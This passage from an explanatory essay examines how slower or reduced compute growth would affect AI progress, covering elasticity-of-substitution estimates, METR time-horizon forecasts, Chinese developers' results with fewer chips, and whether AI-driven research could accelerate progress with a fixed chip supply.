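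The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the trend could change the figure a lot. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that increase with scale and judged them negligible, though it relied on published results rather than controlled experiments.

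*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size. Past data can't show how many they would find, because compute has never stopped growing for long.

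### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A team with fewer chips can choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard formula, here with equal weight on compute and research labour, is:

Research output = (½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

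Output equals the square root of compute times labour when σ is 1, and the smaller of the two inputs when σ is 0. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of research. The table shows how much labour it would need to maintain its output if it lost half its compute, and how much research it would produce if it kept its compute but gained labour.

| σ | Labour needed if compute halves | Output with 10 units of labour | Output with 100 units of labour |
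|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 units | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 units | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | 1 | 1 |

Additional researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, but they soon stop helping if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more compute per employee. That response implies a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.

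But useful tests take more compute as models get larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

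The data are too weak to decide between these results. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and include no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute always equalled a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes, which pushes the estimate towards zero. They warn that the assumption could be badly wrong. In a later paper, Whitfill and co-authors instead assumed that training takes only a tenth of all research and development compute, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute.

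AI developers may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Similar figures from several developers over several years would allow a much better estimate of σ.

### How long could slower compute growth delay AI?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much longer progress would take if compute grew more slowly.

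They assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assumed that only experiments improve algorithms, so extra researchers, whether human or AI, don't help unless they have more compute. Because time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, they concluded that one is proportional to the other:

Future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

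These growth rates are exponential, so twofold growth a year is half as fast as fourfold growth. It takes two years to quadruple instead of one. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to a spending forecast OpenAI made in 2025, in which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The table compares the results with a continuation of the past trend.

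| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

More difficult milestones have longer delays because more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

To check the assumed link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute across a 10,000-fold range, but the gains got smaller at the top. Allowing for these diminishing returns increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model made little difference, as halving compute growth then slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

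The dates in the table are less useful than the rule behind them. OpenAI's forecast is more than a year old, and forecasts of AI spending have risen a lot since then. The steady trend in AI progress has also changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress without a matching rise in compute growth. Because compute and time horizons rose together for years, their trends alone can't prove that one caused the other.

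METR itself expected a milder effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, predicted that compute limits would slow progress somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown.

Together, these approaches give a rough range for the slowdown leading developers face once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The table compares the pace of progress with the pace under fourfold growth in compute. The middle column uses Ho and colleagues' figures and keeps algorithmic progress constant, and the last column uses the proportional rule. Both columns assume that training compute grows as fast as total compute.

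| Growth in compute per year | Pace if algorithms keep improving as before | Pace if algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5-fold | 85% | 66% |
| Twofold | 78% | 50% |
| None | 56% | 0% |

In the last case, progress would fade over several years rather than stop at once. Researchers would still have their existing chips, but new ideas would get harder to find. The effect of a shortage probably lies between the two columns, because finding better algorithms depends on experiments that use chips, but some improvements need little compute.

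Compute growth could slow even without a sudden shortage, because larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips with almost no wait, while one spending $300 billion would wait four or five years, since it may need a new fab.

A sudden cut would be much more damaging than slower growth. A company that lost 90% of its R&D compute would make progress about six times more slowly, according to the LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. The company also has more time to improve its software before it reaches each new level of capability. The post's reasoning leads to this formula:

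Slowdown = 10^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Here ε measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ε is 0.56 and β is 1, for example, progress slows about sixfold. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, progress slows by the full factor of ten. The post's estimate of how much software progress depends on compute comes partly from a poll of AI researchers, so the result could be wrong if they misjudged it.

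### What have Chinese developers done with fewer chips?

US export controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American rivals. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025, China had about 15% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and the United States had about 75%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's systems, so these shares are rough. China's Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

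China's own factories could fill little of the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had been as fast as an H100, they would have provided only 1.5% of the compute added worldwide in 2025. Kessler's department has an interest in showing that the controls work, so Huawei may have made more. Chinese companies had also lost most of their access to foreign high-bandwidth memory.

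Despite this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, as Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Amazon may have given open models a lower priority, but the comparison shows that more chips don't guarantee a better model.

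A three-month lag means a fairly small difference in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it six times as effective each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold in three months. A developer with equally good algorithms but a little less than half as much training compute would therefore be three months behind. With a tenth as much, it would be about nine months behind.

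China's disadvantage in training may therefore be smaller than its small share of world compute suggests. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 15,000 H100s for 100 days, and a well-funded Chinese developer could plausibly obtain that many. The shortage would limit the developer's experiments and the number of customers it can serve more than it would limit training.

Efficient design also helps. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below 10²⁶. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too, with many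 more chips. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't explain why the gap has stayed small.

Copying could better explain the short lag. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids many of the experiments that produced the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved. Still, copying is consistent with a short lag, because a follower can start as soon as a better model comes out. Followers can also learn from published research and from seeing which products succeed.

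The lag behind the best private models is probably longer. Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models"). The November model scored much higher than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a follower that has trained for the same kinds of task. It is unclear how much compute Moonshot used, because Chinese developers can rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

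China's experience is good evidence that a developer can follow the leaders closely with far fewer chips, but it is much weaker evidence about a shortage that affects everyone. If the leading developers had fewer chips, they would produce fewer new models and methods for followers to copy.

### What happens when AI does the research?

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If they can replace human researchers, a developer could run many thousands of AI researchers. Any better algorithms they found would let the same chips run even more of them, which could lead to still better algorithms. The extreme version of this feedback loop is called a software-only intelligence explosion because it would need no additional chips.

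Whether this could happen depends partly on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much the extra researchers can achieve. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double research output. Running them would also use chips that could otherwise be used for experiments.

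The best evidence so far comes from an 11-week study inside Anthropic in 2026, in which METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

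The size of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, still thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

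METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a large role for chips, because Anthropic also uses them for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic did so, less than half of the acceleration came from AI itself. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

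Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

To double the pace of progress with the same chips, AI would have to multiply the effective amount of labour by about 3.5. If R&D compute doubled as well, twice as much labour would be enough. A tenfold acceleration would take 66 times as much labour with the same chips, or ten times as much labour and compute. This formula has a σ of 1, so a fixed supply of chips never stops progress, but each further gain takes much more AI labour. METR's study can't show whether the formula would hold with a fixed supply, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time.

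Algorithms that work best at large scale could make chips more important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example:

Capability = the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute × training compute

Suppose algorithm quality is 8 and training compute is 10, so capability is 80. If AI researchers then raise algorithm quality to 100, capability rises only to 100, because there isn't enough training compute to use the rest of the improvement. If algorithms helped equally at every scale, capability would rise to 1,000.

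Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small in practice. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed by 10% in a small model and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger will look very dependent on scale. But Davidson thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year increases it by only about 40% in three months, so very little of the progress it measures in that time comes from the larger scale, and most of it would continue with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and wants them to publish the data that would test this.

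Each missing chip would also mean more lost progress if research were faster. In Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute slows software progress by 27%, whatever the starting pace. A developer that AI had already made ten times as fast would therefore lose the equivalent of 2.7 years of progress at the original pace every year. Such a developer could afford to pay far more for chips than anyone does now.
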